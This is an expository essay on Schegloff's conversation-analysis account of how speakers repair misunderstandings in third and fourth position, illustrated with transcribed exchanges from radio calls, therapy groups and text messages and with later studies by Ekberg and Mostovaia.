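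A speaker can usually, but not always, tell from the next turn how he has been misunderstood. A man with a suspended driving licence tells a radio host that he works in a driving school. The host takes him for an instructor and asks what he does there, evidently wondering how an instructor manages without a licence. The caller says, "Excuse me?" The host repeats the question, and the caller asks what he means. He can't say "I'm not an instructor" because he doesn't know that the host thinks he is one. The misunderstanding becomes clear only when the host says he assumed the caller works at the school, and the caller explains that he just goes to the motor vehicle office.

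Third-position repair depends on the first speaker recognising the misunderstanding, so Schegloff's collection includes only cases where the speaker did. These cases show how well first speakers can recognise misunderstandings, often within a second or two, but not how often they fail to.

### Repairing trouble without knowing its cause

The form of the repair depends little on what caused the trouble. Vic could see what James appeared to have in mind and rule it out without knowing why James seemed to have misunderstood him. The press officer did much the same in the exchange about the roads, and the staff member in the exchange with Mr Greenberg, though one was correcting a reference and the other an action.

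Schegloff and colleagues had taken a first step towards this idea in 1977, when they separated repair from error. Other researchers, including Freud in his work on slips and those who studied speech errors, had assumed that they needed a theory of what goes wrong before they could explain how people put it right. Schegloff argued that people in conversation manage without such a theory. They use the same few practices to repair problems whose causes nobody has listed in advance.

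He called this independence partial and later gave examples of its limits. "Just kidding", for instance, suits only a mistake about seriousness. In his 1991 chapter he added trouble with hearing, with memory and with whether someone has finished. In a memory example, a woman asks her roommate what the roommate's boyfriend, Stuart, said on the telephone. The roommate asks, "Didn't I tell you?" and the woman says no. When she hears that Stuart is coming, she says, "Oh that's right," and adds that he's going to Berkeley. She is correcting her own "no", which nobody had misunderstood, so "I don't mean X" would have made no sense.

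In the other example, a man calls a radio phone-in and tells a story about a judge who was sick of contracts that give things in big writing and take them away in small writing, and who declared one void. When he stops, the host says, "Mm hm," as listeners do when they expect more. The man then says that what he means is that it could help a woman who called earlier, which is why he called. The host had apparently followed the story and missed only that it was over, so the man supplied its point and ended it again.

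## How a first speaker corrects a misunderstanding in third position

Annie, the press officer at the civil defence headquarters, asked the chief engineer which ones were closed and which were open. Both evidently thought the question was clear, so Annie did not repair it in her own turn and the engineer did not ask "Which what?" in his. He answered "Most of them" and began pointing to places on the map. Annie realized from his answer that he had misunderstood, and while he was still pointing, she said, "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads."

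This is one of Schegloff's main examples of third-position repair. Annie objected only to the engineer's understanding of her question, not to what he told her about the shelters, which may well have been accurate.

Schegloff found that speakers build these repairs from four components: an opening particle such as "no", an acceptance of the response, a rejection of the misunderstanding, and the repair proper, in which they redo or explain the original turn. Speakers can leave out any of the four, but they nearly always keep the rest in this order. Annie used only the last two.

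### The opening "no"

Third-position repairs most commonly start with "no". Speakers may double or triple it, or say "oh no" or just "oh". The particle has to come first because speakers use it to warn the responder that what comes next may interrupt the conversation to fix something.

Schegloff argues that "no" starts a repair here and does not express disagreement, though people also use it to reject claims. When the fire dispatcher said "No, I mean the house number" to the man who had just reported that there was no phone, the dispatcher wasn't suggesting that there was one. The rest of the turn clarified the dispatcher's own question and did not address the man's answer. The position of the "no" also supports Schegloff's argument. Studies by Sacks and Pomerantz had found that people who disagree do not ordinarily begin with a word like "no" straight after the remark they disagree with,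 whereas speakers regularly begin these repairs that way.

A few repairs begin with "well" instead, and Schegloff found that speakers then went straight to the repair proper, as in "Well, I mean". Lerner and Kitzinger's *Well-Prefacing in the Organization of Self-Initiated Repair* (2019) found that speakers use "well" when revising wording that was deficient but not entirely wrong. This would fit the radio host who asked a caller what she was afraid of on bridges and began his second attempt with "Well, I mean, wait a minute", since his first question had been reasonable but hadn't got him an answer.

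### Accepting the response

Bonnie and Jim, the fifteen-year-olds who talked about the Christmas card, also talked about a New Year's Eve party. Bonnie had invited Jim at the last minute, and he wouldn't commit because he had other invitations. She said she wasn't even sure the party would happen, since a bunch of people were saying maybe, and that it was bugging her. After a second and a half, Jim apologized. Bonnie told him, "No, that's okay," and said she could understand, because the party was just a late idea she and a friend had.

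Jim had apparently heard a complaint about people like him who wouldn't give a definite answer. Bonnie accepted his apology and then explained why there had been nothing to apologise for. Schegloff found this accepting component almost exclusively where the responder has heard a complaint and apologised or made an excuse. Portia likewise accepted her sister Agnes's excuse for not visiting, saying "Oh, I know" before she said that she wasn't asking Agnes to come down.

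It makes sense for a speaker to accept an apology before denying having complained. Starting with the denial would take away the reason for the apology, and it would then be too late to accept it. Schegloff also thinks that agreement is best given early in a matter as delicate as a complaint.

### Rejecting the misunderstanding

Speakers can then say what they did not mean. If the responder has mistaken a reference, the speaker usually says "I don't mean" and names the wrong referent, as Annie did with the shelters. If the responder has mistaken the action, the speaker says what they were not doing. Portia said she was "not asking", and Dan, the therapist, said he was "not criticizing" when he remarked on Al's power drive.

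In both forms the speaker names the misunderstanding, so must have worked out what it was. Neither Annie nor the engineer had said "shelters" in this exchange, so Annie had to infer it from the places he was pointing to, and she did so before he had finished pointing.

Some misunderstandings are hard to name. When Alice promised not to prepare anything special, Belle just said, "I don't mean that." She would have struggled to find a short phrase for the difference between a meal without fuss and no meal at all. Schegloff takes "that" as a sign that the speaker has trouble naming the misunderstanding, not that they have failed to grasp it.

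Speakers can also skip the rejection. In the teenagers' therapy group, Dan observes that things are a little different from last week. Louise laughs and says that they were in hysterics last week. Dan says, "No, I mean Al," and Louise says "Oh" and starts talking about Al. Dan never says that he didn't mean the whole group. Schegloff suggests that leaving out the rejection can have the effect of "be that as it may", so Louise's remark can stand as true but beside the point.

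### Redoing the original turn

The repair proper is the component that speakers are most likely to include. Its simplest form is a clearer repeat of the original turn, as when Vic asks James again whether he got his "thing" today, stretching and stressing the words. The civil defence director's repair during the hurricane is more elaborate. He first asks the chief engineer what the weather is like "out in that area now". The engineer reports squalls, a probable wind direction, gusts of sixty to sixty-five miles an hour and sustained winds of thirty-five to forty-five, and is starting on the anticipated duration when the director asks again. This time the director asks how the weather is, "period", outside, and whether it is raining, windy or something else.

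The engineer seems to mutter that this is what he said, and then reports that it's windy and raining. He had understood that the director wanted to know about the weather, and misjudged only how technical an answer the director wanted.

Clearer repeats were infrequent in Schegloff's recordings. Far more often, speakers say "I mean" and then change the original turn in one of four ways. Annie used a contrast, replacing the shelters with the roads. The radio host used two others with the caller who was afraid of bridges. He reformulated his question from "What are you afraid of?" to "What kind of fear is it?" and then gave specific possibilities that the original question had already covered, such as driving off the edge or getting hit. The caller, who had just said she didn't know what she was afraid of, now replied, "Off the edge or something."

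The fourth way is to explain the original remark. A man waiting on the line to a radio phone-in is suddenly put on the air. He says good evening, starts to introduce himself, which callers to this programme are not allowed to do, and breaks off with "oh boy". The host laughs, apparently taking this for enthusiasm. The caller says no, he was listening to the commercial and he's just confused for a minute. He gives the reason he said "oh boy" rather than repeating or rephrasing it. The host stops laughing and says he's sorry, it is a little rattling.

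These categories overlap. When Belle told Alice that she was going out to lunch with another friend, she was both explaining and preparing to reformulate her request as one for only a cup of coffee. Schegloff allowed that there may be other types.

When Ava said "I was just kidding" about the parking place, she dropped the question instead of using "I mean" or offering a better version of it. The conversation soon moved on to something else.

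### Evidence that speakers care about the order

A high school student calls a radio programme about juvenile delinquency in the suburbs. He says he isn't shocked, because these kids don't usually rob to get the object, and many do it to pass the time. Much later, the host says that being unable to get to the drive-in isn't why a kid robs a store and gets away by car. The student says no, he realises that too, but he doesn't mean people who commit major crimes, just school vandalism such as broken windows. His repair contains all four components. The table compares it with four repairs that lack some of them.

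| Speaker | Opening particle | Acceptance | Rejection | Repair proper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annie, about the roads | | | "I don't mean on the shelters" | "I mean on the roads" |
| Bonnie, about the party | "No" | "that's okay" | | "I mean", then why she understands |
| Portia, about visiting | "Oh" | "I know" | "I'm not asking you to come down" | |
| Dan, about Al | | "Yeah" | "I'm not criticizing" | "I mean", then "let's just talk" |
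| The student, about crime | "No" | "I realize that too" | "I don't mean these people who're committing major crimes" | "I mean just" the school vandalism |

Schegloff's better evidence for this order is that speakers interrupt themselves to restore it, since an order that merely recurs might be a coincidence or just the natural way for thoughts to come out. After "I realize that too", the student began the repair proper with "But I mean", abandoned it, put in the rejection, and began again with "I mean".

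Ken does something similar in the therapy group. Roger has been talking about the image he wants people to have of him, and asks whether everybody is like that or whether he is "just out of it". Ken begins, "Not to change the subject but", and Roger tells him not to change the subject and to answer. Ken says "No, I mea", breaks off, and says twice that he is on the subject. He then goes back to "I mean" and replaces his opening with "not to interrupt you but".

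Schegloff classifies "I'm on the subject" as a variant of the acceptance component, because Ken is dealing with what Roger has just said. But Ken is also contradicting Roger, so one could as easily call it a rejection. Either way, it belongs before the repair proper, and Ken broke off mid-word to put it there.

Speakers sometimes depart from this order by putting the acceptance before the "no". In one example, Frieda and Reuben, who work in real estate, arrive for dinner with their old friend Kathy, an academic. Kathy asks whether they got all dressed up just to see their friends. Schegloff hears this as a mock complaint that the friends have become formal with one another. Reuben defends his suit by asking, "Don't you recognize my uniform?" Kathy replies, "Yes. No, I meant Frieda was wearing a fancy dress."

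If she had started with "no", Reuben could have heard it as an answer to his question, meaning that she didn't recognise his uniform and so didn't accept his excuse. "Yes" answers the question, after which she can safely use "no" to start the repair. Dan faced a similar risk when Roger responded to the supposed criticism of Al by saying "so do I". A "no" might have sounded like a denial of what Roger had just said about himself, and Dan left it out and began with "Yeah". Both speakers apparently recognised that "no" could be taken as disagreement in these places, which supports Schegloff's view that they use it for something else elsewhere.

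The explanation of Kathy's repair has implications for other conversations, so it is more than a local reason found after the fact for one exception. If it is right, speakers will generally avoid starting a repair with "no" when the response they are correcting is a yes-or-no question. But Schegloff gives only this one example, and no counts of how often speakers follow the order.

Some readers also suspected that Schegloff had overlooked repairs that took other forms, which would explain why the ones he collected looked alike. He replied that he had recognised several that did not, including "just kidding" and the two unusual cases in his 1991 chapter, the forgotten news about Stuart and the story about the judge. So he was not using the form as a definition, though without counts nobody can say how common the other forms are. His account is still the standard one. In the encyclopedia entry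 *Third position repair*, Mostovaia and Pfeiffer (2023) list the same four components and say that speakers tend to keep them in order. Their two examples, Annie and Portia, are Schegloff's, so the entry restates his findings without testing them on new recordings.

### Where the repair comes

Annie's question is the first turn, the engineer's answer is the second, and her repair is in the third. Most third-position repairs come in the third turn, but the student's came more than a page of transcript after the remark he was repairing. Once Schegloff had described what these repairs look like, he could recognise them wherever they occurred and ask whether the late ones had anything in common with the rest.

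He concluded that the first speaker makes the repair in the turn after the other speaker recognisably responds to the trouble source. Most responses immediately follow the turn they respond to, so most repairs come in the third turn, but the repair comes later if the response is delayed.

The fire dispatcher's repair came two turns late, after the dispatcher's "Sir?" and the man's repetition of his answer. The answer first needed a small repair, perhaps because the dispatcher hadn't heard it properly or couldn't see how it was an answer at all. Vic, by contrast, had to wait because James asked "What?" and then "My thing?" before giving the response that Vic took to be a misunderstanding.

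Ordinary talk can also separate a remark from its repair. When Kathy teased her guests about their clothes, Frieda and Reuben both started to defend themselves, and Frieda went first. She said she was all ripped, and Kathy said she could see the hole. Reuben then offered his line about the uniform. Several turns had passed since Kathy's remark, but he was plainly responding to it, and Kathy made her repair in the next turn. Portia's repair was late because Agnes first agreed with her, which gave no sign of trouble, and only then made her excuse.

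In the radio call, the student and the host went on to discuss why kids have so much time on their hands and how hard it is for them to get around. Neither mentioned robbing until the host brought up "the kid who robs a store", which took the conversation back to the student's opening remark. The host might have said "robs" without thinking of that remark, since the programme was about crime. But the student treated it as a reference to what he had said, and repaired the remark in his next turn by correcting the impression that he had been talking about serious robbery.

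Third position is therefore defined by a response, not by a count of turns. People can respond to something said days or weeks earlier, for instance with "Last week you were saying". Under Schegloff's rule, the original speaker could then make a third-position repair in the next turn.

### Repairs that only happen to come third

Bee asks Ava whether she has a class with Billy this term. Ava says yes, he's in her "Abnormal class". Bee says, "Oh yeah," and is starting another question when Ava adds, "Abnormal Psych."

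Ava's correction is in the third turn, but Bee hadn't misunderstood anything. Bee had accepted the answer and was moving on. Ava was improving her own wording, and would presumably have done so even if Bee had said nothing. In *Third Turn Repair* (1997), Schegloff called corrections of this kind third-turn repairs, to distinguish them from third-position repairs, which the other speaker's response prompts.

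Schegloff argued that third-turn repair is the same as a repair that speakers make in the brief moment after their turn could have ended. Someone in the therapy group says that they are "just working on a different thing" and immediately adds, "the same thing", before anyone else speaks. Ava corrects herself in much the same way, repeating part of what she said and replacing the rest, except that Bee says a quick "Oh yeah" before the correction. Two other features of his examples fit this explanation. The trouble source is regularly at the very end of the turn, where the speaker has no time to fix it before the other person can start. The response is also short, often no more than "mm hm" or "yeah", whereas the responses that prompt third-position repairs are nearly always more substantial.

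The two types can sound alike because speakers use "I mean" in both, as when someone says that a man is going to make his own paintings, hears "Mm hm" and adds, "or I mean his own frames." They are easier to tell apart by what the speaker rejects. Louise tells her mother that she read a very interesting story today. Her mother asks what it was, and Louise says, "Well, not today, maybe yesterday," before giving the title. She is rejecting her own word, "today", whereas Annie rejected "shelters", which she had never said. Mostovaia and Pfeiffer (2023) observe in *Third turn repair* that Louise's correction deals with her own earlier turn and isn't designed as a response to her mother's question.

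Conversation analysts did not always make this distinction. In 1977, Schegloff and colleagues gave three examples of repairs in the third turn: the paintings, Louise's story and Annie's question. According to Schegloff's later paper, the linguist Gillian Sankoff pointed out that the examples were different when she reviewed the article for the journal *Language*.

One of the 1997 examples is still hard to classify because the transcribed words fit two readings. A man tells a radio host that he never saw any action while he was in a civil affairs post, and that he had a very good time. The host says, "Mm hm," and the man adds that he means nothing lewd by a good time. If the "Mm hm" was neutral, the man was only guarding against a possible misreading of his own words. But Schegloff suggests in a footnote that the host may have said it with a leer. In that case, the "Mm hm" showed how the host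 had understood the man, and the man's correction was a third-position repair.

The host answers, "Yes, I know what you mean." He had already claimed to understand by saying "Mm hm", and the man's correction could imply that this claim was wrong. So even a third-turn repair can be awkward in a way the same correction would not have been a moment earlier.

Schegloff also concluded from these cases that a repair after a response need not mean that shared understanding was ever at risk. A speaker who says "paintings" instead of "frames" has a practical reason to correct it, because the listener now believes something false. But Ava corrected the name of the course even though Bee had understood her well enough to carry on. People evidently care about how they put things even when it doesn't affect whether others understand them.

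### A second chance to respond

A third-position repair tells the responder about the mistake and gives them another chance to respond. When Annie redid her question, the engineer again had a question to answer. Schegloff describes this as the repair's main job: the first speaker gets back the place just after the original turn, so that the responder can use it for a better response. The repair proper therefore comes last, so that the responder can answer right away. If Annie had said "I mean on the roads" and then apologised for being unclear, the engineer would have had to wait or answer over her.

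The engineer said "Oh!" and was silent for eight seconds, presumably while he looked at the map again. He then checked that she wanted to know about the closed ones. When she said "Mm hm", he started his list with Broadway.

Other responders change their responses just as visibly. *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space* (Ekberg, 2012) illustrates this with the fire call, in which the man replaces "No phone" with his house number and the dispatcher repeats it. The host who had laughed at "oh boy" apologises instead.

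The first speaker can also tell from the new response whether the repair has worked. With "Oh!" the engineer only claimed to have understood, but answering "Broadway" demonstrated that the engineer was now thinking about roads. In Schegloff's view, the person who was misunderstood judges whether the new understanding is good enough by whether the new response is appropriate. The two speakers don't check whether they would explain the original turn in the same words. Garfinkel had argued that such explaining could go on for ever. Annie had originally asked which roads were closed and which were open, but she was content with a list of the closed ones, perhaps because that was all she needed to know.

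The other person does not always give a new response. Agnes, for example, went on with her excuse after Portia's correction. Someone who says "just kidding" usually doesn't want another response, and the best sign that the correction worked may be that the other person drops the matter.

A repair does not always succeed. After insisting that he was on the subject and replacing his opening phrase, Ken told Roger that he could be sitting in class listening to the teacher while his mind was four million miles away. Roger said that this had nothing to do with it, which was more or less his original complaint. Ken tried again, saying "No" and explaining that he meant he was thinking about what he was going to be someday. Roger laughed and supplied the words "when I grow up."

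## Fourth-position repair and why no later correction is guaranteed

First speakers can correct only the misunderstandings they notice, and sometimes the responder notices instead. Just after New Year, Marty, a visiting researcher, asks the receptionist at his institute, "Loes, do you have a calendar". Loes, who also looks after the supplies, says "Yeah" and reaches for the calendar on her desk. Marty asks if she has one that hangs on the wall. "Oh," says Loes, "you want one," and he says yes.

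Loes had apparently thought that Marty wanted to look up a date. On that understanding his second question was odd, since the calendar on her desk would have done just as well. So she went back to his first question and took it as a request for a calendar to keep. Schegloff calls this fourth-position repair, and it develops in four steps:

1. The first speaker produces a turn.
2. The responder misunderstands it and gives a response that fits the misunderstanding.
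3. The first speaker goes on from that response, and says something that makes sense only on another understanding of the first turn.
4. The responder realises this and says how they now understand the first turn, typically with "Oh, you want…" or "Oh, you mean…".

The first speaker can then confirm the new understanding, and the responder can give a new response.

Some readers objected that Marty had already corrected Loes with his question about the wall, which would make this a third-position repair in an unusual form. Schegloff answered that Marty worded the question as a further request, not as a correction beginning "No, I mean". His better answer was that Marty's question was about which kind of calendar he wanted, while Loes worked out from it that he wanted to keep one.

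This objection is harder to raise when the first speaker suspects nothing. Colonel Lehroff, the civil defence director who asked about the weather, calls the home of the municipal truck yard's manager. Someone answers, Lehroff says "Phil!" and the other person says "Yeh." Lehroff gives his name, hears another "Yeh," and asks whether there have been any requests for trucks. "Oh you want my daddy," says the manager's son, who is also called Phil. Lehroff says yes, and the son tells him his father is out of town at a convention.

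Lehroff had no reason to correct anything after the first "Yeh," because he had asked for Phil and Phil had answered. The son knew that two people in the house were named Phil, but he had no reason to think of it until he heard about the trucks. His repair is the sixth turn counting from "Phil!", because the two finished identifying themselves in between, but it is still in fourth position, since third and fourth position are places in a sequence rather than counts of turns.

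Schegloff had only a handful of these cases and asked readers to treat his description with special caution. He thought they were rare because people catch nearly all trouble earlier. They may also be rare because some responders who realise their mistake change course without announcing it. If Loes had silently fetched a wall calendar, an analyst would have struggled to tell that she had misunderstood.

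### Two understandings of one question

A mother tells her family before dinner that she wants to talk about where she is going that night. Russ says he knows, and he is right that it has to do with the eighth grade. Then she asks, "Do you know who's going to that meeting?" Russ says, "Who." She says she doesn't know. Russ says, "Oh," and suggests Mrs McOwen, Mrs Cadry, some of the teachers and the counsellors.

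Russ first said "Who" even though he evidently had a good idea of who was going. Schegloff (1988), in *Presequences and Indirection*, explains that Russ took the question as a lead-in to some news, like "Guess what". The way to respond to a lead-in is to invite the news, even if one could guess it. When his mother said "I don't know," Russ could tell that there was no news and that she had been asking him. He then answered without first saying "you want to know".

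Schegloff valued such cases because one person interprets the same words twice in almost the same circumstances. He called this "as close as one can get" to an experimental control in natural conversation. He used it to criticise speech act theory, a philosophical account of what people do in saying things. On a simple version of that theory, the mother's question is literally about whether Russ knows, and people ordinarily understand it as a request for the names. Russ first understood it in neither of these ways, then tried the supposedly ordinary interpretation.

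In Schegloff's other example, someone on the telephone asks a friend if he knows where Leo is. The friend says no and waits to be told. When the caller doesn't tell him, he guesses that Leo is in Mexico. After the caller says "I don't know," the friend finally says, "Oh. You're looking for him."

These two cases show that people hear such questions as lead-ins, which the theory had overlooked. But they are poor evidence about which understanding is the ordinary one, because a fourth-position repair happens only when the first understanding was wrong. If Russ had at first taken the question as a request for names, he would have had nothing to repair and the exchange would not be in the collection.

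### Both people correcting at once

Roger heard Dan's remark about Al's "power drive" as criticism of his friend, and both speakers then repaired the misunderstanding at the same moment. While Dan was explaining that he wasn't criticizing (third-position repair), Roger talked over him with "Oh you wanna talk about him" (fourth-position repair).

Roger started speaking just as Dan began his explanation, so he can't have been reacting to it. He had heard only Dan's "Yeah," which accepted Roger's "so do I." Schegloff thinks this agreement made Roger realise he might have misunderstood, perhaps because a critic of Al would hardly have accepted Roger's defence so readily. Dan said "let's just talk," and Roger said "Alright."

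Both repairs give the responder another chance to respond to the original turn. The first speaker creates this chance in third position by redoing the turn, and the responder creates it in fourth position by restating the turn as they now understand it. Phil's son used this chance to tell Lehroff about the convention, which is a sensible reply to someone who has asked for his father.

### Which turns people can still repair

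Schegloff set out the opportunities for repair over six turns in which A asks questions and B answers. In every turn after the first, the speaker can use the turn for repair instead of carrying on.

| Turn | Speaker and ordinary next step | Signal trouble with the other's last turn | Correct the other's misunderstanding of one's own turn (third position) | Revise one's own understanding of the other's turn (fourth position) |
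|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A asks | | | |
| 2 | B answers | Turn 1 | | |
| 3 | A asks | Turn 2 | Turn 1 | |
| 4 | B answers | Turn 3 | Turn 2 | Turn 1 |
| 5 | A asks | Turn 4 | Turn 3 | Turn 2 |
| 6 | B answers | Turn 5 | Turn 4 | Turn 3 or turn 1 |

At turn 4, Loes said "Oh, you want one." She could have answered Marty's question about a wall calendar, or said "One that what?" if she hadn't caught it. If his question had shown that he had misunderstood her "Yeah," she could have corrected him. Instead she revised her understanding of turn 1.

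Each turn therefore has its own repair space, the set of later opportunities to repair it, and several of these spaces overlap as a conversation continues. At turn 6, B may return to turn 1 because something in turn 5 may be the first sign that B misunderstood turn 1. Schegloff left out other long-distance possibilities to keep the diagram simple. Ekberg adds some of them: A can still make a third-position repair of turn 1 at turn 5, B can still make a fourth-position repair at turn 6, and so on with no obvious end, as long as somebody says something that exposes the misunderstanding.

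A speaker's position is counted from the turn they treat as the source of trouble, so speakers partly choose which position they occupy. At turn 4, B is in second position relative to turn 3 but in fourth position relative to turn 1. B may also decide against repair, for example by laughing at an odd remark as if it were a joke, or by noticing a misunderstanding and letting it pass. However, Schegloff did not think that people could deal with every kind of trouble from every position.

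### What the first speaker has to recognise

To make a third-position repair, the first speaker has to recognize both that the response rests on a misunderstanding and what that misunderstanding is. Otherwise they would not know what to reject or explain. When they do recognize it, Schegloff expects the general preference for self-correction to lead them to repair their own turn rather than question the response.

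The driving-school caller, who had lost his licence, did not meet this condition. He and the radio host were already misunderstanding each other when the host asked what he did at the school. When the caller first said where he worked, the host repeated, "In a driving school." The caller apparently thought the host had recognised him, because he said they had spoken many times. The host then wondered aloud how the caller could make a living. The caller said he managed, because he went by bus and "the fellas" drove him over. He was explaining how he got to work without a licence, but the host wanted to know how he could teach driving without one.

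When the host asked what he did at the school, the caller could not see the source of the confusion. He could only say "Excuse me?", which signals trouble with the host's question but not with his own earlier answer. He found out what the host had assumed only because he was puzzled and kept asking.

First speakers can also see a misunderstanding where there is none. Mostovaia (2021), in *Selbstreparaturen in der schriftlichen Interaktion*, a study of German and Russian text messages, gives an example in which a daughter who is watering her mother's plants asks if it is normal for the leaves of the balcony plants to be so dry. Her mother says yes, they're already old. The daughter replies that no, she means the new ones indoors that they ordered on the internet. Her mother had meant those plants all along, and says that this is why she wanted to repot them. The daughter's correction had the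 usual form, but she was the one who had misunderstood, because she took "old" to mean that the family had owned the plants for a long time.

### What "last structurally provided" means

Schegloff called repair after the next turn "the last structurally provided defense of intersubjectivity in conversation". A defence is structurally provided if it arises from the way people organise talk, without anyone having to plan a check. Third and fourth position arise because people ordinarily respond to a turn and then go on from the response.

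After those positions, in Schegloff's words, "there is no systematic provision for catching divergent understandings". People can still correct a misunderstanding later, for example if one of them works it out on the way home and telephones the other, but nothing in the organisation of talk leads them to do so. Their best chance is that the misunderstood remark becomes relevant again, which may never happen.

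"Last" therefore does not refer to a length of time, since a third-position repair can deal with something said weeks earlier. Talk is organised so that people can correct an old misunderstanding once somebody brings it up, but this does not ensure that anybody will.

Schegloff applied the label to third position alone at the start of his article, and to third and fourth position together once he had described both. Albert and de Ruiter's (2018) overview of the field, *Repair*, applies it only to third position. This makes little practical difference, since the first speaker can use third position, and the responder fourth, to catch the same kind of trouble. Albert and de Ruiter add that once people have closed an exchange, a later conversation to sort out a misunderstanding counts as a new episode. On their view, the earlier exchange was still successful enough for its participants at the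 time.

### The argument about Korea and Vietnam

In the late 1960s, a man calls a radio phone-in to talk about a possible American withdrawal from Vietnam. The host brings up the Korean War and says that during the peace talks he saw groups in the streets of Seoul urging people to oppose a settlement. The caller objects that those are not the conditions "that prevail there now". A little later, the host says that South Vietnam's territorial integrity is "why we're there". The caller asks whether "we" aren't there because of United Nations doctrine.

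The host uses "there" to mean Vietnam, while the caller uses it to mean Korea. The caller is right about Korea, as the host later agrees, but the host thinks he is talking nonsense about Vietnam. He asks where the caller got "that cockeyed idea". The caller says, "What do you mean," which is an ordinary way to signal trouble, and the host answers, "U.N. doctrine." The caller now knows which words the host objected to, but the misunderstanding came from the word "there".

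The host and the caller continue to argue about whether "we" represent the United Nations "there", and neither names a country again before the call ends. The host tells the caller to check his facts and says he will refrain from telling him that he doesn't know what he's talking about. When the caller says he read it in the newspapers, the host tells him to switch newspapers. Schegloff reports that they are practically shouting by the end.

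Both men had the opportunities listed in the table throughout the argument. They did not use them to clear up what "there" referred to because each could explain the other's answers without supposing a misunderstanding. The caller sounded badly informed about Vietnam to the host, and the host sounded badly informed about Korea to the caller, so each attacked the other's facts. The driving-school caller, by contrast, kept asking because the host's question made no sense to him.

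The host had told the caller to look it up and call back. Several calls later the caller is on the air again, citing page 717 of the 1968 *World Almanac*, which says "we're there" under United Nations command. The host tells him to wait, begins "Now either we're talking about," breaks off and says, "Oh you're talking about Vietnam." The caller says he's talking about Korea. The host had named the wrong country, but naming any country was enough to reveal the problem. The host explains that the misunderstanding was why he had been arguing, and apologises.

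Schegloff attributes this second chance to the radio setting. The programme was still running and open to callers, so the caller could ring the host again after their quarrel. Elsewhere, two people who had parted so angrily might never have spoken again, and they could not have learned from their first conversation why they had disagreed. Even the second call could have gone wrong, because the caller began by saying "there" again, and the host would have thought the almanac contained the same absurd claim about Vietnam. Schegloff points out that a husband and wife, an employer and employee or two heads of state could part in the same way, with much worse consequences.

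### A correction after the exchange is over

Sometimes a person discovers the misunderstanding without a second conversation, but too late to repair it in the usual way. Ekberg analysed a telephone call recorded in 2008 at an Australian service that helps older people live at home. Michelle, a coordinator, tells her client Barry that the woman who usually helps with his grocery shopping is away, so Mandy will come instead, at one o'clock. Barry says this is a bit late but doesn't matter.

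Michelle then moves on to a different service without naming it. She says Cindy has broken her wrist, so it will be Emma again on Thursday, and she thinks Barry had Emma last time. Barry, still thinking of the shopping, says, "I had Suzanne."

Michelle says "Pardon?" and Barry repeats the name. She asks if he had Suzanne, and he says yes. He doesn't explain further, because he thinks he is stating a plain fact. She says "oh okay" but mentions that the office has put Emma down, and Barry tells her that Suzanne has only just started working there. Michelle promises to look into it. When she asks once more if the arrangement is all right, he says, "Either, yes." She thanks him and seems about to end the call when he interrupts, "Oh I thought you was talkin' about the grocery."

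Ekberg argues that this is not a fourth-position repair, although it resembles one because Barry says "Oh" and reveals that he misunderstood something earlier. Michelle had not just said anything that exposed the mistake, and Barry had to interrupt her to mention it. He was also not preparing to give a new response, since he had already accepted the arrangement and his acceptance still stood. Ekberg calls his remark a post-completion account because he was explaining a disagreement after that exchange had apparently finished. He may have wanted to explain it before Michelle checked her records and began to doubt his memory.

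The explanation may not have worked. Michelle starts to agree, then says "oh no that's going to be Mandy" and spends some time describing Mandy to him. She tells him who will be doing the shopping next but says nothing about Emma or Suzanne, so she may not have connected his remark with their disagreement. Ekberg suggests that she was now less sure he had followed the first part of the call.

Ekberg concludes that people can repair trouble only within the sequence in which it arose. One telephone call is weak evidence for such a general limit, which also seems to conflict with Schegloff's view that someone can return to a remark made a week ago and so make it repairable again. The two views are compatible if returning to an old remark counts as reopening the sequence. Barry's case better supports the narrower claim that people can reveal a misunderstanding even when nothing in the immediately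 preceding talk has prompted them, but must then create the opportunity themselves.

### Settings that change the opportunities

Schegloff was describing conversation, in which people can usually respond at once. He expected that other ways of taking turns would give people different chances to repair misunderstandings. Novice performers often learn not to correct their slips in front of an audience, and experienced performers and religious officials also avoid doing so, partly because spectators have no accepted way to join in. A wedding guest who mishears a vow can't very well ask "Who?", and the couple hear no response that would reveal the misunderstanding. Schegloff suggested that where noise prevents talk, as it does for riveters on a tall building, researchers look to the gestures and the work itself for ways of catching misunderstandings.

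Schegloff cites Button's *Answers as interactional products* (1987) on the absence of third-position repair in job interviews. Button examined one answer from a candidate for a teaching post and argued that interviewers use the interview's organisation to make sense of attributing personal characteristics to the candidate. If interviewers leave a misunderstood question uncorrected, they may judge a candidate on an answer to a question they did not ask. A close study of one answer can show how this might happen but not how often it does.

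Text messaging keeps most of the opportunities for repair but changes their timing. Writers can revise a message before sending it, and readers don't see those repairs. Meredith and Stokoe (2014), in *Repair*, call this "message construction repair" and distinguish it from the repairs that both people can see. They studied one-to-one Facebook chat and concluded that it is an adaptation of spoken conversation, and that researchers had been too quick to assume large differences between the two.

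Mostovaia puts more weight on the differences. People finish a message before anyone else can read it, and messages appear in the order they reach the server, so an answer does not always appear next to its question. She therefore argues that researchers can't apply the repair positions from speech directly to writing. In 17 German cases and four Russian ones in her collection, writers corrected a misunderstanding after seeing the reply. These made up about 8 and 7 per cent, respectively, of the repairs that writers began and completed themselves. All but two of the corrections came in the writer's next message.

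In one of the two later ones, a student texts a friend that she is bored, and he says he is watching "Walt", meaning the television series *Breaking Bad*. She asks, "Wo bist du?" ("Where are you?"). He says he is at home and asks where she is. She answers that she is at university, adds that it is boring, and only then explains that she meant where he was in the series. According to the recorded times, she sends this correction an hour after his answer. He replies two hours later with "Achso" ("Oh, I see") and tells her what has just happened in the plot.

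## What it shows when a response goes uncorrected

First speakers usually carry on after a response without correcting it, and the responder can take this as a sign of having understood. Schegloff thought that analysts could generally do the same. He wrote that once a turn has passed through its repair space without being repaired, one may treat the understandings people have displayed of it as ratified. But he called this "not a foolproof test" and warned that first speakers sometimes notice a misunderstanding and let it pass.

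### Letting a misunderstanding pass

Ann tells her sister Betty on the telephone that Bud, Ann's husband, might go back up to the boat. She adds that he is out riding a bike and thought he'd get a paper. Betty concludes that he "didn't go golfing then". Ann replies that she can't go in a boat for a long time, and that "he" says no boating and no golf. She evidently thinks Betty was talking about her. She may have missed that the remark was about Bud because Betty started to say "fishing" before changing it to "golfing", and because the sisters were partly talking at once.

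Betty could have said "No, I don't mean you, I mean Bud." Instead she says "Awww", which is a suitable response to Ann's complaint. Then she asks, "Bud wasn't playing golf?" Ann says no, and Betty says "Oh."

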